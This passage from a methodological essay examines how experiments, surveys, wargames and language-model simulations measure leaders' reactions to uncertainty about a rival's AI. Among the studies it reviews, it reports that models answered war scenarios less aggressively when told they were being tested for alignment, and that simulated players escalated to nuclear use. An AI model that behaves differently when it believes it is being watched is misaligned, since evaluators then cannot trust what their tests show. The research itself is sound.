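Polls that force a choice have the same limit. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if that might give China the lead. It also cites a March 2025 survey in which most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Voters seem to want both safety and the lead, and to choose safety when they can't have both.

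But the choice depends on America having a lead to lose. If opinion in April was similar to opinion in June, far more voters thought China was already ahead than thought America was. Those who thought China was ahead may have seen little to lose from stricter rules. A pollster could test this by first telling random groups of voters that America leads by a year, that the countries are level or that China leads by a year. If support for stricter rules were lower in the first group, the majority for safety would partly reflect a belief that America had already lost its lead.

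### What happens when firms learn about their competitors

Economists use a test similar to the factual one that GovAI wanted for countries, called an information-provision experiment. Researchers ask people what they believe, tell a random half of them the true figure, and then compare the two halves' beliefs and plans. The initial answers show whose estimates are too high or too low.

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran an experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms. About 3,080 firms answered the main questions. Each estimated what share of its competitors, meaning firms of similar size in the same sector, used AI, robotics or both. A random half then saw the share from the previous year's survey. Every firm then predicted its competitors' use in 2027 and stated its own plans.

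The firms had fallen well behind events. On average they underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points, and 93 percent guessed too low by at least 2.5 points. The information changed their expectations and some of their plans:

| Outcome for 2027 | Effect of the information | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors using AI or robotics | Up 8.1 points | Below 0.001 |
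| Firm plans to use robotics | Up 6.7 points, from 37.6% to 44.3% | 0.029 |
| Firm plans to use predictive AI | Up 2.1 points | 0.515 |
| Firm plans to use generative AI | Down 0.2 points | 0.955 |

Dividing the effect on plans by the effect on beliefs gives a rough measure of how strongly firms follow their competitors. For robotics it is 6.7/8.1, or about 0.8 points for every extra point of expected competition. Cullen and colleagues get 0.704 with a better method, which also uses the fact that firms with larger errors had more to learn.

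The 90 percent confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues still think the effect on AI was clearly weaker than the effect on robotics. They suggest that many firms planned to use AI anyway, and that firms feel less urgency to match competitors' experiments with a new technology than their use of long-established robots. But the 6.9-point difference between the estimates for robotics and generative AI could be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 4.4 points if the estimates were independent. The robotics result is also uncertain, because a Bonferroni correction for three technologies would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017.

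People also hold on to what they already believe. Cullen and colleagues estimate that firms gave the new figure a weight of 0.26 and their earlier belief a weight of 0.74. A firm that had guessed 30 percent and then read 55 percent would settle on

0.26 × 55 + 0.74 × 30 = 36.5 percent.

An experimenter who tells people that China is a year behind shouldn't assume that they now believe it.

A survey about rival states should lock each answer before showing the next page. In the study by Cullen and colleagues, most firms answered online or in a document where they could go back and change their first guess after seeing the true figure. Some apparently did, so the researchers had to estimate what those firms had originally believed.

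### From firms to states

Governments might well respond like Italian manufacturers, which buy more of a technology when they learn that rivals already have it. But firms may follow competitors because they fear falling behind, or because they take competitors' choices as evidence that the technology works. Cullen and colleagues found slightly larger effects in markets dominated by a few firms, where fear of competition should matter less, though the difference could be chance. They think firms acted partly because they learned from their competitors' choices. If governments follow rivals for that reason, news of a rival's progress would lead them to copy useful technology rather than race, and copying is easier to combine with safety rules.

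Cullen and colleagues describe a study of German firms by Menkhoff (2025), which found that giving firms information about AI increased their use of it. The firms learned both how much AI raised productivity and how many others in their industry had adopted it, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

The Italian firms learned how common a technology was among many competitors, not who was ahead. A state usually worries about one or two rivals, and a small gap with one of them may matter more than an industry average. The firms' figure also came from a central bank's survey. Nobody has an equally reliable figure for how far one country's AI is ahead of another's, and an intelligence agency's estimate would probably persuade people less. Most importantly, a firm that learns it is behind can't bomb its competitor's data centre, so the experiment is evidence about racing but not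 about attack.

A few very small online pilots have asked about attack directly. In one, about half of 42 members of a messaging channel imagined being the US president. They read that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, that China would soon hand it control of the military, and that their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Thirty-eight percent authorised the strike, but with only about 21 readers, the true share among similar people could be from about 21 to 59 percent. Nobody decided on a strike after reading a different scenario, so the result is not a treatment effect and does not show whether people were reacting to the breakthrough, the secrecy or the unanimous advice.

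In that pilot's random comparison, which concerned cooperation, people who had read about the crisis gave slightly higher probabilities that the United States and China would agree on such things as inspections or a joint pause in AI development (p = 0.04 for all four questions together). Two later pilots, with 39 and 40 people, found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. One used a strike scenario, and the other led people through questions about whom they would trust with superintelligent AI. With groups of about 20, a study can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the later results don't contradict the earlier one. Support for cooperation also started high, which left little room for it to rise.

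In the later strike scenario, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorised the attack. A gap this wide is unlikely to be pure chance, even in such a small sample, but the researcher could not assign people's politics at random, so ideology may not be the cause. The gap still suggests that a larger study should balance the groups by ideology.

A larger study could randomly assign participants to four groups, telling each that the rival's AI is far behind, slightly behind, slightly ahead or far ahead, and keep the rest of the crisis the same. It would ask everyone separately about cutting safety to go faster, accepting joint limits and attacking. The race models predict that people will be most willing to cut safety when the rival is slightly behind or slightly ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* implies that support for attack will be highest when the rival is far ahead, while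 Burdette and Demelash's argument suggests it will be highest when the rival is far behind. Distinguishing 40 percent support from 50 would take about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in total, which is fewer than Zhang and Dafoe surveyed.

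## Can language models stand in for human players?

A study of how people respond to the size of a rival's lead in AI would need about 1,540 participants, and nobody could recruit that many generals or ministers. Some researchers therefore use language models as simulated players, because a model can answer thousands of versions of a scenario in a day, enough to cover every combination of conditions in a large factorial experiment. The answers are evidence about the models, but they are evidence about people only if people respond to the same information in the same way as the models, and nobody has shown this for information about a rival's AI.

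### One crisis, two kinds of player

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, and to language models. The conference version covers 107 experts. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the scenario, a US carrier group faces a large number of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advised the US president and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon's accuracy was high or low and whether its crew had much or little training. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties. For the second move, the researchers also randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. Each model simulated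 80 games, ten for each of the eight combinations, and wrote out the team's discussion before giving its decisions.

| Players | Weapon accuracy | Crew training | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| GPT-3.5 | No effect | Effect | Effect |
| GPT-4 | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| GPT-4o | No effect | No effect | Effect |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced the experts' pattern exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. "No effect" here means no statistically significant effect, and with 24 teams per condition, the human experiment could reliably detect only very large changes, such as a rise from 31 to 69 percent in the share of teams choosing an action. A model unaffected by the sentence about accuracy would also have matched the experts. Only the treatment for China's response had a significant effect on the human players, and it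 varied what China wanted, while no treatment varied what players knew about China's AI.

The models' individual choices were less similar to the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched on fewer actions. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more, though only to select targets. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels.

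Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the models' choices. This is a serious flaw in a substitute for people. Hawks and doves can react in opposite ways that cancel out in an average, and an experiment can detect this only if its players differ from one another.

The simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, whereas one human team in the International Crisis Wargame impeached its own leader. Simulating longer discussions made the models' choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but it also made all three models choose more actions than the experts did. A researcher could therefore change how aggressive the models appear just by asking for more dialogue.

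### Similar averages can hide different effects

Experiments on uncertainty are about differences between groups, and a model can match people's average answer while getting the difference wrong. In this invented example, each figure is the share choosing a forceful response:

| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Average | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 50% | 40% | +20 points |
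| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 40% | −20 points |
| Model C | 5% | 25% | 15% | +20 points |

Models A and B both match the human average exactly, but an experiment using A would suggest that ignorance of a rival's AI capability has no effect, while one using B would suggest that it makes leaders cautious. Model C is far more peaceful than human players, but it is the only one of the three that would show the correct effect of ignorance. Researchers can't tell which kind of model they are using unless they already know how ignorance affects human players.

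### Thousands of answers from a few models

*The Prompt War*, Chupilkin's study of military intervention, shows both the appeal and the limits of using language models in place of human players. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 128 vignettes, each a different combination of seven factors. An early version ran each vignette 100 times, while the current one runs each ten times. In the early version, high domestic support raised GPT-4o-mini's willingness to invade by about 26 points on a 100-point scale, and a high probability of victory raised it by 23. Severe consequences, such as military deaths or international condemnation, each lowered it by 6 to 9 points.

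None of the seven factors concerned a rival's AI or how much anyone knew about it. The most relevant factor was whether the window of opportunity was about to close, since a closing window is a classic motive for preventive attack. In a scenario about spheres of influence, a closing window raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 19 points but had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's. The models' average scores in that scenario ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. If researchers used one of these models to test whether leaders attack when time is running out, the result would depend on which model they chose.

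Running a model again on the same text is like asking one respondent the same question again. It gives a better estimate of that model's typical answer but no information about how other models, let alone people, would respond. In the terms used for wargame teams, all the answers from one model form a single cluster.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a decision about starting a war. Varying five factors with two levels each produced 32 versions. Each model answered every version ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 answers.

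The extra sentence cut average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale. The standard error of that drop would be about 0.3 points if 12,800 independent people had given the answers, but it is about 1.3 when clustering by model is allowed for, as Chupilkin did. The data are therefore about as informative about the average drop as 560 independent answers. Asking each model a thousand times instead of ten would hardly improve the estimate, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences among the models. The 20 models are probably not fully independent either, since some share a developer and many must have learned from the same texts.

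The added sentence also changed how the models responded to the facts of the scenario. Without it, the probability of success was the most influential factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths were the most influential factor for 12, mostly because success and domestic support counted for less. The models as a group did not give clearly more weight to civilian deaths. People seem less sensitive to such hints, since revealing the hypothesis barely changed the effects in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys. With models, anything in the prompt that resembles a safety test could change the effect under study.

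Even the language of the prompt is worth testing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes nine rounds of an escalating crisis in advance, varies only the language, and asks the model for one final decision. It suggests prompting in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to launch a nuclear strike. The same design would suit research on a rival's AI, varying a sentence about the rival's capability instead of the language.

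Collecting many answers at low cost also can't make up for an incomplete experimental design. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds framing sentences to nuclear scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the sentence about an existential threat always appears alongside another treatment, so its separate effect can't be estimated, however many runs are done.

### Where does the escalation come from?

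Early simulations gave language models a reputation for aggression. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five models play out conflicts among several countries. All five escalated to some degree, often through arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a 21-game tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

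The tournament did not test uncertainty about capability. Payne gave the two states fixed profiles, one technologically superior and the other stronger in conventional forces, and did not randomise what either side knew. The models cited precise figures for both sides' nuclear strength, so they apparently knew the balance of forces. Payne notes that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models despite having nuclear superiority, and concludes that capability is useless without the will to use it. But those games can't show how much capability matters, because capability did not vary between them.

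The models did have to guess each other's intentions. In games without a deadline, their forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Some of the worst mistakes came when a model was confident. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. This resembles the misplaced certainty that some theorists fear in human leaders, though Claude misjudged its rival's resolve rather than its weapons.

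Payne describes the models as having distinct strategic personalities, with Gemini as the "madman". Part of that may come from the roles they were given, because the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Claude also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" when it played that leader.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines may have caused this difference, but they came with different stories, including one about fear of a first strike and another about the survival of a regime, so higher stakes could also explain it. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two explanations. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

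Other simulations suggest that the rules of a game can matter as much as the players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, and again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

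League and Dawson propose that objectives cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had attributed it to the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Both explanations may be right, since an order to win could lead models to apply what they learned from those texts. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot distinguish the explanations. If they had run each version three times, the p-value would be 0.1 even if players used nuclear weapons in all three games of one version and none of another. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. A two-by-two experiment, with or without an order to win and with or without a menu, would separate the effects of these two factors and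 would cost very little to run with models.

A game that almost always ends in nuclear use also leaves little room to measure whether uncertainty makes that outcome more likely. If 95 percent of games go nuclear when players know the rival's AI capability, uncertainty could raise the rate by at most five percentage points. A researcher would have to choose rules that make nuclear use less common, but those rules might also change the effect of uncertainty.

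### Rehearsing an experiment with models

Payne believes simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where models reason as people do and where they don't. Panda and Reddie think treating games between models as wargames is a mistake, because wargames are meant to study human judgement under pressure. They would use models to write scenario material, draft answers to questions players might ask, and look for inconsistencies before anyone plays.

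Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people bring grudges, loyalties and poor memories to a game, just as leaders bring them to a crisis. Random assignment spreads grudges evenly between an experiment's groups, so using models without grudges would not change the difference between groups if grudges only made everyone a little harsher. But people with grudges may also be the ones who take "unknown" to mean "ahead of us". In that case, removing grudges would remove part of the effect.

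Matlin and Riedl (2026) go further in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. They argue that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the use is safe. Their concerns include that models lack strategic imagination and that a model can act as both player and umpire, so its output determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test models that might influence real decisions.

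Their rule allows researchers to rehearse a human experiment with models, because the results would inform the next draft of a scenario rather than a government's policy. A researcher could show a model fifty ways of saying that a rival's AI capability is uncertain and ask what each one implies about the rival's strength and intentions. If one wording makes the rival sound hostile, the researcher can rewrite it and check the new version with a small group of people. A false alarm would waste an hour's work. But even if the model's answers reveal no problems, people may still infer something unintended from the text, so a rehearsal can't show that a scenario is free of problems.

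Using models to predict the size of an effect is riskier. Suppose a model predicts that not knowing a rival's AI capability raises the share of forceful choices from 40 to 60 percent, and the researcher recruits the 95 people per group needed to detect that increase. If the share among people actually rises only to 50 percent, the study has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. A prediction of no effect could do more damage, because the researcher might drop a treatment to which people would have responded. Defense One (2025) warns of false precision when people trust simulated actors, and that risk is greater when results appear in a table based on thousands of answers.

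### Running the same experiment on both

The way to settle whether models can replace people is to run one randomised design on both and compare the effects:

discrepancy = effect of the treatment on the model − effect of the treatment on people.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight language models bargain over Greenland, with no human players. It recommends a comparison in which policy students or experts get the same role instructions and eight actions as the models.

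Researchers comparing models with people should do more than check whether both effects are significant, as the results of Lamparth and colleagues show. They should decide in advance how large a discrepancy between the effects they would tolerate, then use an equivalence test. With a limit of 10 percentage points and a model whose own effect is known almost exactly, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about 430 people per group, even if the true discrepancy is zero. The first comparison therefore saves no recruiting. Models would save effort only if they then predicted the effects of treatments that researchers had not yet tried on people.

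The test could use the same three briefings as a larger repeat of the CSIS game, describing the rival's AI as equal with high confidence, equal with low confidence, or unknown. The researcher would choose the model and the prompt and record the predicted differences before surveying people, because someone who tried twenty models with ten prompts each would probably find a match by luck. The human results should also be new, because a model's training data may include accounts of published experiments, including the International Crisis Wargame, and the model could reproduce their findings without being able to predict the results of new experiments.

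## Do choices in hypothetical crises show what leaders would do?

Even if researchers could perfectly predict how experts respond to a briefing, real leaders might respond differently. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings and times. Random assignment makes for a fair comparison among the participants in the situation they faced, but it doesn't guarantee that the result holds beyond them. A finding about a rival's AI might not carry over because leaders differ from participants, a real crisis differs from a survey or a game, a real rival differs from an invented country, or AI has changed since the experiment. Researchers know most about the first of these differences.

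### Do leaders respond like everyone else?

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, of experiments that researchers had run on both an elite sample and ordinary citizens. The elites included politicians, civil servants and military officers. As Guntermann and Lenz (2022) explain in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, he compared the effects of 162 treatments from 26 studies:

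difference = effect on elites − effect on the public.

The difference between elites' and the public's responses was statistically significant for 39 treatments (24 percent), but for only 19 (12 percent) after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer concluded that the two groups usually respond alike.

When elite samples are small, failing to find a difference between elites and the public is weak evidence that they respond similarly. Suppose an experiment has 500 citizens and 50 politicians in each condition, and about half of each group choose force. The treatment's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 29 percentage points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

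Guntermann and Lenz raise another problem, which is that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either the public or elites. After they removed placebo tests and other unsuitable cases and pooled near-duplicates, only 28 of the remaining treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. The two groups will look alike if neither responds to a treatment. Where a treatment significantly affected both groups, the effects differed 63 percent of the time.

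That figure probably overstates the gap between elites and the public, because significant effects in small elite samples tend to be exaggerated. Effects of different sizes can also point in the same direction, though some do not. In one study that Guntermann and Lenz highlight, citizens expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought, if anything, that violence might help. In the surveys on automated nuclear threats, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use but barely changed that of MPs.

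Elites are less willing than the public to support nuclear use. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public and on US military officers and strategists, and found the officers and strategists significantly more reluctant. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the elites. *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports a similar gap in Europe, although the vast majority of both groups opposed nuclear use in all four scenarios. Surveys of the public are therefore a poor guide to how often leaders would use nuclear weapons.

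Experiments on the public could still be a good guide to what changes leaders' minds, even if leaders would escalate less often than the participants. Leaders might be far more restrained than the public whatever they know about a rival's AI, but not knowing the rival's capability could still raise the share who choose to escalate by the same number of percentage points in both groups.

Whether two groups respond alike also depends on how the response is measured. Suppose not knowing a rival's AI capability multiplies the odds of choosing force by 1.5 in both groups. The share choosing force would rise from 50 to 60 percent among the public, but only from 5 to about 7 percent among leaders. The leaders' increase in percentage points is less than a quarter of the public's, even though the relative effect is the same.

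Demographic differences may explain part of the gap in opinions between elites and the public. Across twelve rounds of foreign policy surveys between 1975 and 2018, Kertzer found correlations between elite and public attitudes of 0.38 to 0.80, which rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after he adjusted for demographics. That is a reason to weight public samples to resemble leaders. But a high correlation does not rule out a consistent gap, because the correlation would be perfect even if officers were 30 points more reluctant than the public on every question.

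A recent experiment shows how levels and effects can come apart among elites themselves. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes the study, which covered 103 British MPs, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Participants imagined that they were their country's national security adviser. Iran had attacked their forces with missiles and nerve agents and killed at least 4,700 troops, and their leader was weighing a nuclear response against a conventional one. The researchers randomly told participants that 81 percent of the public either supported or opposed nuclear retaliation. (A third of the government employees read nothing about public opinion, and the table leaves them out. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the sample sizes.)

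| Likely to advise nuclear use | Public opposed | Public in favour | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 23 points | 12 to 34 |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% | 16 points | 5 to 27 |
| UK MPs | 19% | 35% | 16 points | −1 to 33 |

MPs were the least willing to advise nuclear use, but public support changed their advice as much as it changed British officials' advice. The effect had the same direction in all three groups, though its size is much less certain, since the true effect on MPs could be close to zero or twice the estimate. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the same kind of information changed advice by only 9 to 11 points, and the difference was statistically significant only among British officials.

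"Elite" is also a broad label here, since the officials worked on policy and answered through an online survey platform, but few are likely ever to brief a president. Still, the result gives researchers a second reason to survey the public. If leaders respond to public opinion and the crisis isn't secret, voters' views of a rival's AI can influence a decision even when leaders would have reacted differently on their own.

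### What a survey leaves out

Real decisions have components that surveys lack, as the political scientist Teppei Yamamoto told MIT News. In a crisis over a rival's AI, these would include the fear of being responsible for a war, lack of sleep, secrecy and government procedures. Neither group in an experiment experiences these, so their absence doesn't bias the comparison between the groups. It matters only if one of them would change how uncertainty about the rival's AI affects decisions.

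Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A participant who orders a strike in error loses nothing, while a leader could lose a city, so leaders should be more cautious overall. Leaders also have a stronger reason than survey respondents to think about what "low confidence" means, so those words could affect their decisions more.

The effect of fatigue is just as hard to predict. An exhausted leader might stop noticing the difference between high and low confidence, or might assume the worst whenever anything is unclear. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officers to read the same vignette at the start or the end of an overnight exercise.

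Secrecy reduces the number of advisers and may exclude the people who best understand the technology. But leaders can order more intelligence before acting, an option that vignettes often omit. The uninformed players in the CSIS game and the professionals in Whyte's simulations both wanted to learn more. Participants who can choose only among actions must act without information that a leader might first try to get. Adding an option to wait, with a stated disadvantage, would fix this.

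In a bureaucracy, information about uncertainty that an experiment gives directly to participants may never reach the leader. An analyst may write that the estimate of the rival's AI is weak, and an official two levels up may drop the caveat when summarizing the report. The average effect of uncertainty across crises would then shrink, as it does in a survey when participants miss the key sentence. Departments also draw up the leader's options and may leave out the ones they dislike.

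### Checks against real behaviour

Comparing survey answers directly with real choices would best address these doubts. Researchers have made a few such comparisons, but none about war.

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities read a leaflet about each immigrant applying for citizenship, then decided by secret ballot whether to accept the applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used those votes as a benchmark for survey answers. In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities to judge invented applicants, using the same seven characteristics that the leaflets had described. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia were rejected at rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

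The most accurate survey design showed two applicants side by side in a table. It almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and its average error across 21 effects on voters' decisions was 2 percentage points. But it underestimated how often voters rejected applicants, predicting a rate of 21 percent when the real rate was 37 percent.

The other results are less encouraging for research on crises. A crisis vignette usually describes one situation in a paragraph, and the equivalent design was among the least accurate in the Swiss study, even though it most resembled the real leaflets. That design showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. About 72 percent of people who saw it accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the side-by-side tables. People who always give the same answer pull every estimated effect towards zero, so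 a vignette may show no effect simply because its readers were bored.

University students and staff did worst. They also compared applicants side by side, but they showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and one of the estimates was off by 28 points. Surveys can also produce effects that real voters don't show. When respondents in the main sample had to pick one of two applicants, being born in Switzerland appeared to add 21 points, although length of residence had hardly mattered in the referendums.

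In a study by Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Hungarian respondents rated in 2022 how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data in various hypothetical studies. Nine months later, the same people received a real invitation. Of 769 eligible people, 62 percent consented and 21 percent handed over their data. The correlation between what they had said and what they did was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Attitudes better predicted stated willingness, while demographic characteristics better predicted real donations.

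This is a reason not to use vignettes to forecast what a particular person will do. It is weaker evidence about treatment effects, because the real study did not randomise the features that the vignettes had varied. A vignette could predict poorly who will act and still give the right average effect of, say, a larger payment. Kmetty and Stefkovics describe the wider evidence as mixed. They cite an earlier study in which about 80 percent of people said they would share Facebook data but only about a third completed the process, although fairly similar factors predicted stated willingness and completion.

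Even if such studies found that survey answers matched real behaviour perfectly, they would provide only limited evidence of what leaders would do in a war. Swiss voters decided alone, with the relevant facts on a leaflet, and the applicants could not retaliate. Researchers could also compare the survey with thousands of similar votes, but nobody has a comparable set of crises in which chance determined what leaders knew about a rival's AI. Psychological theory also suggests that intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the outcome or face high personal risk, and a nuclear crisis involves both.

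### An invented rival or a real one?

In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) questioned experimenters' common assumption that adding context to a scenario reduces their control and makes the results harder to generalise. They tested it by running experiments in more and less abstract versions. Presenting a situation as hypothetical made little difference to the results. Extra contextual detail weakened treatment effects, and the results sometimes depended on who the actors were.

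The finding about detail suggests that short vignettes may exaggerate the effect of uncertainty. A sentence about low confidence stands out on half a page, but it is easier to miss in a real briefing that also covers troop movements, allies' demands and the state of the markets. Inattentive participants make the effect look smaller instead. Nobody has measured either bias for a crisis over AI, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

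Using an invented rival raises a harder problem, because it keeps out beliefs about China or Russia that would be part of a real leader's decision. Those beliefs may determine how a leader interprets not knowing a rival's capability. An adviser who thinks Beijing hides its strengths may take "unknown" as a sign that China is ahead, while one who thinks Moscow boasts about weapons it can't build may take it as a sign that Russia is weak.

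In one scenario from the 2025 study of MPs and officials, for example, India was deciding how to respond to a Pakistani nuclear attack. All three groups thought Indian nuclear retaliation was 13 to 25 points more likely when they read that the Indian public supported it. They might have dismissed the same poll from a country whose leaders don't face free elections. A scenario about "Country B" would have to describe B's political system to show which reaction to expect, and each such detail makes B more like a real country.

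An invented rival is therefore better for testing theory, and a named one for forecasting how leaders would treat that rival. A researcher who wants to do both can randomise the rival's name and the confidence of the capability estimate, and the interaction will show how much the effect of uncertainty depends on the rival. Comparing separate scenarios is not enough to isolate the effect of the name. The study's scenarios named Iran, North Korea and India, but they also differed in who had used nuclear weapons first and whose leader had to decide, so differences between the results can't be attributed to the country names.

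### How quickly do the results age?

The CSIS players met in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and discussed automated warning systems, data centres and targeting. Someone who read the same briefing in late 2026 might instead imagine general-purpose systems that plan and act largely on their own, so an identically worded treatment could produce different beliefs.

A simple approximation shows why this matters:

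effect of the text = change in belief × effect of that belief on the choice.

Suppose each extra percentage point in the perceived chance of a disarming strike makes participants one point more likely to choose force. If reading "unknown" raised that perceived chance by 2 points in 2023 and by 10 points in 2026, its effect on the choice of force would also grow from 2 points to 10, even though people responded to danger in the same way. A researcher who had recorded only the choices could not tell whether the perceived danger had changed or people's response to it had.

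Not all findings become outdated so quickly. The survey that reproduced the main pattern of the Swiss referendums took place more than ten years after them, and Hainmueller and colleagues point out that attitudes to immigration had stayed fairly stable. If a major event might have changed opinion, researchers can repeat the survey, as Logan did with separate samples of the American public before and after the war in Ukraine began.

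There is little reason to expect such stability about AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. They leaned towards safety over speed and would not make general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority. They disagreed about whether people would notice a loss of control over AI before it mattered. Some urged governments to treat AI as a strategic environment rather than a tool to buy.

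People with these views could take uncertainty about the capability of a rival's AI to mean that the rival might lose control of it. That fear differs from the fear of a disarming strike and could lead to a different choice, such as offering the rival help with safety or a hotline for accidents. An experiment in 2026 that measured only military responses could miss such a choice.

The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how much practitioners' beliefs have changed since 2023. Its sample may also include too many people who worry about AI, because they may have been more willing to take part in a project funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The foreword presents the number of participants as a protection against bias, but a larger sample reduces only random error. It wouldn't correct the bias if worried people were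 more likely to answer.

Anyone repeating the 2023 game should keep the original wording for at least one group and ask all the players what they think the rival's AI could do. Their answers would help show whether a new result came from a larger sample or from a change in how people understand AI.

### When is the direction of an effect safe to carry over?

The overall level of force that participants choose in an experiment is the least reliable guide to what leaders would do. Levels of support for nuclear use differed between elites and the public, and levels of support in Swiss surveys differed from those in actual votes. The size of an effect is somewhat more reliable, but it changes with how much attention participants pay, how detailed the scenario is and what people currently believe about AI. The direction of an effect is more reliable still, because most of these influences make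 an effect larger or smaller without reversing it.

Direction can reverse, though, when people react to the same information in opposite ways. Suppose ignorance of a rival's AI makes 70 percent of participants fearful and 20 points more likely to choose force, and makes the other 30 percent cautious and 20 points less likely. The average effect is

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = +8 points.

If the proportions were reversed among leaders, the effect on them would be −8 points, even though each type of person reacted exactly as in the experiment.

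News that the public supports a strike probably makes few people less willing to strike, so the direction of its effect in experiments should carry over to leaders fairly well. Generalizing from experiments on uncertainty about a rival's AI is harder, because theory gives good reasons to expect both fear and caution. A finding that this uncertainty makes people more aggressive would be a better guide to leaders' choices if it held separately among hawks, doves, officers and diplomats, and if researchers classified participants before they read the briefing.
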